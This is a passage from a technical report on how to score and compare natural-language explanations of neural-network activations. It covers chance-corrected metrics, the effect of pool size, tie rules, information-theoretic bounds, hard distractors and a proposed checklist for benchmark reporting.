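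After correcting for guessing, Chalnev's result is 0.957 and Denamganaï's is 0.949, so the two still look alike. The correction changes little because guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time against 999 distractors and 2.5% of the time against 39. It doesn't account for the added difficulty of choosing from the larger pool.

This correction works only if the listener either knows the answer or guesses. The table shows two invented sets of explanations. In one, every explanation has u = 0.025, so each random distractor has a 2.5% chance of outscoring the source. In the other, 95% of the explanations are perfect and the rest lead to random guesses.

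| Distractors | All u = 0.025: accuracy | Corrected | 95% perfect, 5% guesses: accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.955 | 0.95 |
| 39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.951 | 0.95 |

As the pool grows, the corrected score for the first set falls almost as fast as the raw accuracy, because the errors come from distractors that fit the explanation slightly better than the source does. The corrected score for the second set is the same at every pool size.

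Dividing by the chance level instead, (s − c)/c, creates a worse problem because the highest possible score then grows with the pool. Coutanche and colleagues used this formula in 2016 to compare studies that decode what people see from their brain activity. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, point out that no theory justifies it. The formula gives 956 for Chalnev's result and 37 for Denamganaï's, but the highest possible score among 40 candidates is 39. A listener with 5% accuracy among 1,000 candidates would score 49, which is higher than a perfect listener's score among 40.

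### The adjusted mean rank index

Link prediction researchers often compare results from knowledge graphs of very different sizes. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Paris, capital of, France". A model takes a fact with one entity missing and ranks the candidates for the gap.

Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, compare the mean rank MR with the mean rank expected from guessing:

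adjusted mean rank index = 1 − (MR − 1)/(E[MR] − 1), where E[MR] = (N + 1)/2

The index is 1 if the source always ranks first, 0 on average if the ranking is random, and −1 if the source always ranks last. A mean rank of 5 gives 0.11 in a pool of 10, where random ranking would average 5.5, and the same mean rank gives 0.99 in a pool of 1,000.

Berrendorf and colleagues tested the index on entity alignment, the task of matching entities between two knowledge graphs. The candidates usually come from the test pairs, so a smaller test set means a smaller pool. Some earlier studies moved more and more pairs from the test set to the training set, saw scores rise, and concluded that the extra training data helped. Berrendorf and colleagues show that part of such a rise comes from the smaller pool alone. When they evaluated one unchanged model on test sets of different sizes, its mean rank grew almost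 in proportion to the size, while the index hardly changed. Measured by the index, extra training data did help, though each addition helped less.

The index does not make two datasets equally hard. TransH, a link-prediction model, had a mean rank of 2,126 on one dataset and 219 on another with about a third as many entities. Its index was 0.896 on the first and 0.970 on the second. Berrendorf and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to factors other than size, such as the first dataset having fewer links.

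If pools differ in size within one evaluation, the largest ones dominate the index. Suppose one source ranks last among 10 candidates and another first among 1,000. The index is 0.98, although one of the two tests went as badly as possible. Calculating the index for each test and then averaging gives 0.

### Other metrics and z-scores

Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, extend the same idea to other metrics. For a metric M,

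adjusted M = (M − E[M])/(best possible M − E[M])

where E[M] is the expected value for random ranks. For hits at k, which is recall at k with a single right answer, E[M] = k/N. With k = 1, the result is the chance-corrected accuracy above. For mean reciprocal rank, the expected value is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.08 in a pool of five and 0.50 in a pool of 1,000.

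The test of this adjustment covered four models and four datasets, with between 14 and about 40,000 entities. Mean reciprocal rank tended to be lower on larger datasets, and the adjustment removed this pattern except on the smallest one. Before the adjustment, the model TuckER seemed to do better on the dataset with 14 entities than on the one with about 40,000, but afterwards it did better on the larger one.

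For a given set of pools, the adjustment only shifts and rescales the scores. Anyone who knows the pool sizes can therefore apply it to old results. But it can't change which of two methods scores higher on the same pools, so it can't fix a wrong ranking caused by a small sample of distractors.

Hoyt and colleagues also propose a z-score, which divides M − E[M] by the standard deviation of M under random ranks. For top-1 accuracy over n independent tests, this is

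z = (s − c)/√(c(1 − c)/n)

(The variances in their appendix are too large because they divide by n where they should divide by n². The code of PyKEEN, a software library for link prediction that includes these metrics, has the correct version.)

A z-score is useful for checking that a weak result is better than luck, but it doesn't measure the quality of explanations. It measures how strongly the data rule out guessing, and it grows with the number of tests. Chalnev's result has a z-score of 956 and Denamganaï's has 37, and nobody suspected that either came from guessing. If Denamganaï had run 4,000 tests instead of 40, with the same pool size and accuracy, the z-score would have been 375.

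### Ties

All these metrics need a rule for candidates with equal scores. Ties are very unlikely when the listener compares vectors, but they are common when a language model answers yes or no, or rates each candidate from 1 to 10.

Berrendorf and colleagues found four rules in published link-prediction code. Suppose a listener gives all ten candidates in a pool the same score.

| Rule | Rank of the source | Adjusted mean rank index |
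|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: first among its equals | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic: last among its equals | 10 | −1 |
| Non-deterministic: wherever the sorting program puts it | 1 to 10 | −1 to 1 |
| Realistic: the average of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks | 5.5 | 0 |

With the optimistic rule, a listener that ignores the explanation gets a perfect score. It can also get one with the non-deterministic rule if the program stores the source first. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rule, but only three of the more than two dozen implementations they list used it. PyKEEN allows adjusted indices and z-scores only with realistic ranks.

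The realistic rule suits mean rank and AUC, where it amounts to counting each tie as half a win. It suits top-1 accuracy less well, because a source that ties with one other candidate for first place gets a rank of 1.5, which counts as a miss, although breaking the tie at random would succeed half the time. In the example with ten equal scores, top-1 accuracy would be 0 and the chance-corrected score −0.11, as if the listener were worse than guessing. A fairer rule for top-1 accuracy gives a source that ties for first place a credit of one divided by the number of tied candidates.

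### Lineup AUC

Lineup AUC needs no correction for pool size. It averages comparisons between the source and one distractor at a time, so a guessing listener is expected to score 0.5 whatever the pool size. Any other listener's expected score also stays the same, provided the distractors are drawn at random from the same population.

If all pools have the same size, the adjusted mean rank index is 2 × AUC − 1, which is the AUC corrected for chance, so the two contain the same information.

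The drawback of AUC is that it gives no special weight to the top of the ranking. A source that always ranks second among 1,000 candidates has an AUC of 0.999 and a top-1 accuracy of zero. An AUC of 0.99 means an average rank of about 1.1 in a pool of 10 but 101 in a dictionary of 10,000 features.

Neither Chalnev nor Denamganaï published the AUC for these two tests, and top-1 accuracy alone doesn't determine it. Nine of Chalnev's 1,000 sources ranked anywhere from sixth to last, so the AUC is between 0.991 and 0.9999. Two of Denamganaï's 40 sources did not rank first, so the AUC is between 0.950 and 0.999. The ranges overlap, so either system could have the higher AUC.

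### Information in bits

Another approach is to convert each score into the minimum information an explanation must carry for a listener to achieve it. Choosing one of N equally likely candidates with certainty takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the pool. A perfect score therefore shows that the explanation carries at least log₂ N bits, and no score in that pool can show more. This limit is 10.0 bits for 1,000 candidates and 5.3 bits for 40.

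Fano's inequality extends this to imperfect scores. Suppose the listener is wrong in a share e of tests. Someone who knows only the listener's choice still has to find out whether it is right, which takes up to

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits on average. If the choice is wrong, finding the source among the other N − 1 candidates takes up to log₂(N − 1) more. The choice must therefore carry at least this much information about the source:

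I ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

| Result | log₂ N | h(e) | e log₂(N − 1) | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% among 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 9.3 bits |
| 95.0% among 40 | 5.32 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 4.8 bits |

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simpler form, I ≥ (1 − e) log₂ N − 1, which lowers the two figures to 8.5 and 4.1 bits. By the data processing inequality, which they also explain, a choice based on an explanation can't contain more information about the source than the explanation does, so the minimum for the choice is also a minimum for the explanation.

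This argument has three conditions:

- **Every candidate is equally likely to be the source.** Both experiments meet this condition, because each activation in the pool served as the source once.
- **The pool itself doesn't give the source away.** If a researcher starts from a source and adds its nearest neighbours, a listener may find the source by picking the candidate in the middle. The calculation would then credit the explanation with information that came from the pool.
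- **The error rate is the true one.** Denamganaï's 95.0% comes from 40 tests, and the lower end of its confidence interval is about 83%. At that accuracy, the minimum is 3.8 bits.

The figures of 9.3 and 4.8 bits are minimums, and most of the difference between them comes from the two pools' different ceilings. They therefore don't show that Chalnev's descriptions carry twice as much information as Denamganaï's explanations, which may carry far more than 5.3 bits, the most that a pool of 40 can measure.

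Zheng and Benjamini warn that such a minimum can be far too low, and they propose an estimate with no ceiling. It treats the listener's score for each distractor as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score for the source as a draw from one with mean √(2I). Top-1 accuracy is then

A = ∫ φ(z − √(2I)) Φ(z)^(N − 1) dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and I is in natural units (one unit is 1.44 bits). Solving for I gives about 18.5 bits for Chalnev's result and 11.5 for Denamganaï's.

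Under several further conditions, the formula provably becomes exact as the number of dimensions in the data grows while the information stays fixed. The formula also assumes that the candidates are drawn at random and that the listener makes the best possible use of the explanation.

We can check the formula against the image-identification experiments described earlier by estimating I from the smaller pool and predicting accuracy in the larger one. Kay and colleagues measured 92% accuracy among 100 images. The formula then predicts 78% among 1,000, and they measured 82%. Accuracy in the other experiment was 38% among 45 images. The formula then predicts 20% among 200, and the measured figure was 29%. Both predictions are too low, but they are much closer than the 43% and 1% we get by assuming the same error rate for every distractor. The formula predicts 76% among 1,000 activations for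 Denamganaï's system, but nobody has tested this.

A perfect score makes this estimate infinite, so Zheng and Benjamini recommend first shifting the error rate slightly towards chance. With 40 tests, the estimate then depends heavily on the size of the shift.

A related minimum, called InfoNCE, uses the listener's scores as well as its choices. If s₀ is the score of the source and s₁ to s_K are those of the distractors, the minimum is the average of

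log₂(exp(s₀) / mean of all N values of exp(s))

This lower bound can't exceed log₂ N either, since the mean is at least exp(s₀)/N. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the bound is loose whenever the true information exceeds log₂ N. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that the proof of the bound requires independently drawn distractors. Without them, the estimate can be higher or lower than the true information, so researchers shouldn't use it with distractors chosen to resemble the source.

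### Why none of these corrects for difficulty

The constants in these corrections depend on the number of candidates, not on their content. For example, perfect retrieval of a contract from a pool of nine certifies 3.2 bits, whether the other eight are recipes or contracts.

Adjusting for chance doesn't account for how hard the distractors are. In Denamganaï's lineups, which had eight distractors each, the explanations had a lineup AUC of 1.0 against explanations of other conversations and 0.60 against versions with one false claim. Chance is 0.5 in both cases, so the adjusted values are 1.0 and 0.20. No formula based only on pool size can remove this gap, because the pools are the same size.

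Some researchers choose not to compare scores from different pools at all. *HDND* (2026) reports top-10 accuracy for a system that retrieves words and sentences from brain recordings, but warns against comparing the word and sentence scores directly, because the candidates and the representations of the targets differ.

### Measuring difficulty with a reference listener

One way to measure difficulty is to give the same pools to a fixed reference listener. A researcher can then replace the perfect score in the chance correction with the reference score:

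(s − c)/(s_ref − c)

A similar calculation is possible for the video-question experiment of Zhang and colleagues, where the reference is a writer (the model that could see the expert's comment) rather than a listener. The best video model scored 11%, a random order scored 5%, and the reference scored 66%, so the best video model got about a tenth of the way from chance to the reference. Without the reference, it would be hard to tell whether the model scored 11% because its questions were poor or because the pools were nearly impossible.

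For the lineups with false claims, the reference could be the score of the untested listener that reads only the conversation. A score near 1.0 would show that the true and false explanations are easy to tell apart, so the 0.60 would count against the autoencoder. A score near 0.5 would suggest a problem with the lineups, such as original explanations that were already false.

The reference needs access to the information that settles the question. A listener that reads only the conversation might score near chance on claims about what the model is planning, even if the activation clearly distinguishes the true claim from the false one. The pool would then look impossible only because that listener had no access to the activation.

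### Anchor sets and item response theory

Two tests can also share some explanations, so that these are scored with both kinds of pool. The change in their scores shows how much harder one pool is, and a researcher can adjust the scores of other explanations by the same amount. Exam boards use shared questions in a similar way to put different versions of an exam on one scale.

This correction works if a harder pool affects all methods equally. We can check this using results from Dallmann and colleagues, who tested four recommender systems against 100 random films and 100 films sampled by popularity.

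| Recommender | Uniform distractors | Popular distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.768 | 0.628 | 0.140 |
| NARM | 0.764 | 0.628 | 0.136 |
| SASRec | 0.798 | 0.656 | 0.142 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.763 | 0.663 | 0.100 |

Any of the first three would be a good anchor for the other two. But using GRU as the anchor for BERT4Rec gives a predicted score of 0.623, which would rank BERT4Rec last of the four when it actually ranked first.

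Delisle and Tan's tests of explanations also gave mixed results. For random features, hard distractors lowered the AUC by about the same amount with standard autoencoders and with the bypass method, so either could have served as an anchor for the other. For the most important features, the drop was almost twice as large with bypass, perhaps partly because the hard distractors differed between the two methods.

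Item response theory, which also comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a retrieval test, the questions would be the individual pools and the test-takers would be the methods. A simple version with guessing is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the method and b is the difficulty of the pool. For a single pool, the chance-corrected accuracy is then 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))), which depends only on the difference between θ and b. A corrected score of 0.5 could come from a weak method on an easy pool or a strong method on a hard one.

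To separate ability from difficulty, a researcher needs to test several methods on overlapping pools. Chalnev and Denamganaï studied different models and have no explanations in common. Adding the same amount to ability and difficulty in only one of their experiments would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the statistical model can't be used to compare their results.

The model also assumes that a method with higher ability has a better chance on every pool. BERT4Rec's move from last place to first contradicts this, because a single ability per system can't produce both rankings. A model with several abilities could fit, perhaps one for distinguishing topics and one for distinguishing details. Denamganaï's explanations would then score high on topics and low on details, and anyone comparing two methods would have to decide which ability matters for the intended use.

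## What should a benchmark report?

The corrections in the previous section need information that few papers publish, such as the rank of every source or how the researcher chose the distractors. Reporting the ten items below would supply it. The list is a proposal, although some of its items are already common practice.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Pool size, and the population the candidates came from | Accuracy falls as pools grow, so scores from different pools look more alike than they are |
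| Accuracy at several pool sizes, up to the whole population if affordable | The winner in a small sample may lose in the full ranking |
| Separate results for random and hard distractors | Vague or false explanations can do well against random distractors |
| How the researcher found the hard distractors, and with which model | The choice can favour or handicap one of the methods |
| Share of distractors checked, and how many were also correct | Good explanations lose points to hidden correct candidates |
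| Best explanation-free rule and a shuffled explanation, on the same items | The construction of the items can give away the answer |
| The listener, and everything it can see | A listener trained with the explainer may understand words that mislead everyone else |
| Rule for ties | An optimistic rule gives a perfect score to a listener that ignores the explanation |
| Intervals from resampling sources | Many comparisons from a few sources look too precise |
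| The pools and the rank of every source | Nobody can recalculate the score with another metric or pool size |

Chen proposes a strict test that combines the two controls. A score is evidence about the explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation on the same items, and if shuffling the explanations lowers it to that rule's level or below. The researcher should list these rules before looking at the data.

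Some designs provide both controls without extra tests. Suppose every activation in a pool of 1,000 serves as the source once. A rule that ignores the explanation picks the same activation each time, so it is right once in 1,000 tests. If the real explanations retrieve their own activations 95.7% of the time, explanations swapped between activations can be right at most 4.3% of the time.

A benchmark should report confidence intervals computed by resampling sources, because comparisons that share a source are not independent. In the lineups of Denamganaï, the true explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. If these were independent, the true loss rate would be below 0.9% with 95% confidence. But they come from only 40 conversations, so the share of conversations with at least one loss could be as high as 7.2%. When the score is perfect, every resample is perfect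 too, so resampling gives an interval of zero width and the researcher has to calculate the limit from the number of sources instead.

### Two published results in the template

Chalnev's retrieval result was a sanity check in an interim report, so the gaps in the table are not surprising.

| Item | Chalnev | Denamganaï |
|---|---|---|
| Pool and population | Partly: 1,000 middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B, from unspecified texts | Yes: one activation from each of 40 WildChat conversations; lineups of up to nine explanations |
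| Several pool sizes | No: 95.7% among 1,000 | No: 95.0% among 40 activations |
| Random and hard distractors | No: one pool of unknown difficulty | Yes for explanations: lineup AUC of 1.0 and 0.60. No for activations |
| Source of hard distractors | None used | Yes: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed one, two or four claims |
| Distractors checked | No | Partly: a language model checked the rewrites, but not the explanations of other activations |
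| Controls | Not reported, but they follow from the design | The same for the 40 activations; missing for the false claims |
| Listener | Yes: the encoder trained with the describing model; it reads only the description | Yes: the reconstructor; it scores each explanation separately against the activation |
| Ties | Not reported, but unlikely | Yes: none, because the scores are real numbers |
| Intervals | No | Partly: for the lineups, but not for the 95.0% |
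| Pools and ranks | No | No, apart from one worked example |

Readers can calculate some missing figures themselves. If Chalnev's 1,000 tests were independent, the 95% interval would be 94.3% to 96.8%. But the post doesn't say how many texts the activations came from. If several came from the same passage, each would have hard distractors in the pool, and the result would be more impressive than if all 1,000 came from unrelated texts. The interval should also be wider, because tests on activations from the same passage may succeed or fail together.

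Denamganaï doesn't report how many distractors each lineup with false claims had. Many lineups had fewer than the planned eight, and without the exact numbers readers can't calculate the chance level for top-1 accuracy.

It is also unclear how reliable the check on the rewrites was. The judging model called identical explanations the same 97.5% of the time and heavily damaged ones different every time. These are the easiest cases, so they don't show how often it misjudges a change to a single claim.

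An explanation-free rule might do well in these lineups by picking the text that differs least from the rest. Each rewrite differs from the original in one claim, but two rewrites will often differ from each other in two, so a reader could find the original without the activation. The reconstructor can't use this rule because it scores each explanation separately, but a language model that reads the whole lineup could.

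### What current benchmarks record

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates more than 200 sparse autoencoders with eight metrics, one of which is a form of detection. It requires every metric to be deterministic and reproducible, and publishes the results on Neuronpedia. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the listener in the detection test judges 14 texts of 21 tokens for each feature. Two texts contain the feature's strongest activations, two come from the rest of its activation range, and ten are random.

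SAEBench specifies the pool and where its texts come from, but it has no hard distractors. The score is plain accuracy, so a listener that always answers "no" gets about 71% if none of the random texts activates the feature. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake 75% for a good score. Adding the "always no" score to the results would take no extra listener calls.

Neuronpedia keeps more detail about its fuzzing tests. For each stored run, anyone can download the texts, the activations and the listener's answers. But it doesn't store which tokens were marked, and the server's list of software dependencies doesn't specify which version of the code marked them. Chen recalculated the scores from the stored answers, and 112 of 1,001 runs had a different score from the one displayed. The averages were close (0.838 and 0.845), but a benchmark should publish the formula along with the answers.

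A list of settings can't replace the items themselves, because even an accurately reported setting can mislead readers about the test. In the version of EleutherAI's Delphi software that Chen examined, the option for centring texts on the strongest activation is reversed, so "true" leaves the texts uncentred and "false" centres them. Predicting activity at one fixed position has a correlation of about zero with the real activations when the option is "true" and 0.466 when it is "false".

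Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give a good example of what papers using this kind of software report. They name the corpora and the listener (Llama 3.1 70B) and specify 500 features, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts each. They do not say how they chose the non-activating texts, and their table of scores has no intervals. The gaps between methods are up to 15 percentage points, so noise from the choice of features is a smaller concern than whether the gaps would remain with harder distractors.

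Bazzani and Mossing, who study natural language autoencoders, follow the advice on intervals, though they don't use retrieval. They train each version with three random seeds, resample the evaluation items and show the results for individual seeds. They also leave their fabrication test out of comparisons between versions because its results varied too much between seeds.

### What the researchers themselves recommend

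The proposal's controls come from Chen, who wants benchmarks to report every score alongside the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting how well the listener predicts differences between tokens within a text, separately from differences between whole texts.

Denamganaï argues that retrieval measures where an explanation came from, and that researchers should not report it as a measure of truth. To measure truth, they can test explanations against equally specific false ones. Denamganaï also suggests giving the same lineups to every kind of monitor, including models that read only the conversation, and reporting how much access to the activation adds. Monitors used in practice also need a threshold, which researchers could set to give 1% false positives on control data.

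Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist and a stability check. One of their measures is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much a feature's score changes when the researcher repeats the test under different conditions. They count 0.75 or more as good. For detection, the ICC was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other when only the wording of the explanations changed. With new draws of activating texts, it was 0.18 and 0.07. The draws in that experiment were unusual and may exaggerate the problem, but an interval from resampling features would miss it entirely, because each feature keeps the same texts. Researchers should therefore repeat at least part of the test with new texts.

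EleutherAI warned in 2024 that random counterexamples provide little information about an explanation's precision, which supports reporting scores on hard distractors separately. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing autoencoders at several levels of sparsity (the number of features active at once) because many scores depend strongly on it. Bazzani and Mossing recommend a wide range of evaluations, especially ones that resemble real audits and have known answers.

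### How much would it cost?

The compute required depends mainly on the listener. A listener that compares vectors needs 200 runs of the network for 200 explanations, however many activations are in the pool. Denamganaï ran all the experiments on a single AMD graphics processor.

Suppose a researcher tests explanations of 200 features against a shared pool of 1,000 features, including those 200. For each explanation, the listener, a language model, scores every candidate in a separate call, in which it is given a few short texts that activate that candidate.

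| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| 200 explanations, each with the shared pool of 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 50 hard distractors for each explanation | 10,000 |
| The same hard distractors with a shuffled explanation | 10,000 |
| Every candidate with no explanation | 11,000 |
| Checking whether each hard distractor is also correct | 10,000 |
| Total | 241,000 |

With a shared pool, testing shuffled explanations takes no extra listener calls, because the listener has already scored every source against every explanation. The same scores also give the average accuracy for random pools of every smaller size.

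Nelson and colleagues paid about $800 for 766,350 relevance judgments from GPT-4.1. At that rate, the whole design costs about $250, including about $30 for the controls and the check for correct distractors. Replacing the pool of 1,000 with a full dictionary of 16,384 features would take 3.3 million calls and raise the cost to about $3,400. That is affordable for a public benchmark but may be too expensive to repeat for every experiment in a paper.

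Detection takes less compute per judgment. Chen estimates that judging 100 texts for each of 100,000 features would cost $58 with Jev, and cites an estimate of $588 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding 100 hard texts per feature would roughly double those amounts.

At 15 seconds each, one person would need about 42 hours to check all 10,000 hard distractors. Checking a random 200 would take 50 minutes and estimate the share that are correct to within seven percentage points. A language model can check the rest, and comparing its answers with the person's on those 200 would show how often it is wrong.

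### Fixed or refreshed pools?

If a benchmark publishes its pools, developers can tune their methods to them, even unintentionally. Anyone who tries 20 prompts and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck on those items. Keeping the pools secret would prevent this, but would also stop outsiders from finding flaws such as the cues in Neuronpedia's tests.

A better solution is to publish both the pool and the code that built it, and to use that code to draw a new pool regularly. The supply of new texts and activations is practically unlimited. Because the procedure stays the same, a method that nobody tuned to the old pool should get about the same score on the new one. A drop larger than sampling noise would be a sign of tuning. The old pool should stay available so people can reproduce earlier results.

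Another option, from information retrieval, is to add judgments as new systems are evaluated. Nelson and colleagues started with five retrieval configurations and reached 62 in four weeks. For each new one, they judged only the documents that no earlier configuration had found. Reusing judgments saved them about 80% of the work. They also simulated adding 11 systems to four datasets in 500 random orders. Systems swapped places only when their final NDCG at 10 differed by less than 0.001.

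This approach only partly suits explanations. Search queries stay the same when a new system arrives, but a new explanation method produces new text, so someone has to check again which distractors that text is true of. Labels that don't depend on the explanation, such as whether a feature is active on a text, can be reused indefinitely. New distractors also make the test harder, unlike new relevance judgments, which add information about documents. Anyone who adds distractors that the latest method failed on therefore has to retest all the earlier methods too.

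### Do hard distractors favour the model that found them?

A benchmark should report whether the systems it uses influenced the choice of candidates. Neighbours from one autoencoder's dictionary may be harder for that autoencoder than for another, and a listener that helped choose the distractors will be tested on ones it is likely to mistake for the target. The influence can also be indirect, since the model that rewrote explanations for Denamganaï comes from the same family as the autoencoder's verbalizer.

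Naming the model lets readers consider this possibility but doesn't remove the bias. A researcher can test for the bias by finding hard distractors in two ways, such as by decoder direction and by text embedding, and reporting the results separately. If the same explanation method wins both times, the way the distractors were found probably isn't why it won. If the winner changes, readers need to know that before they rely on either result.

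The model that checks the distractors raises a similar concern, though some evidence suggests that rankings can change little when a different model does the checking. When Nelson and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat all of GPT-4.1's judgments for one dataset, the two models disagreed on 27% of the documents, but the rankings of the 11 systems based on each model's judgments still had a correlation of 0.89.

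### Is one number needed for a ranking?

A leaderboard needs a single number to sort by, and readers may ignore a table with ten entries per method. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for sparse autoencoders, combines two scores into one and subtracts a penalty based on sparsity. Its developers chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement with existing evaluation methods, so any flaws in those methods could carry over into the combined score. Karvonen and colleagues argue instead that no ideal metric exists and that a range of metrics gives a better picture of quality.

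Under this proposal, a benchmark can still have a headline number, as long as its designers choose it before seeing the results and publish the other numbers alongside it. Top-1 accuracy in the full dictionary suits someone who has to pick the right feature from a dictionary, while lineup AUC against false versions of the explanation suits someone checking claims about an activation. If two methods rank in opposite orders on these tests, a combined score would hide that each is better for a different job.

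### A version for small studies

A study with little time or money could test 50 explanations against a shared pool of their 50 sources, with five hard distractors for each explanation. This takes about 3,300 calls, including the shuffled explanations and the test without explanations, and costs less than $4 at the price above. One person can check all 250 hard distractors in about an hour.

The report could then fit in a paragraph and a small file. The paragraph would state where the pool and the hard distractors came from, how many of the hard distractors were also correct, which listener was used, and how ties were handled. It would also give top-1 accuracy and lineup AUC for both kinds of distractor, with intervals, next to the two controls. The file would list the candidates and the rank of every source. The study could leave out larger pools and the second way of finding hard distractors.

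With 50 sources, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a study of this size can detect only large differences from published results. Comparing two methods within the study is often more precise if both explain the same 50 sources, because the researcher can compare their ranks source by source.
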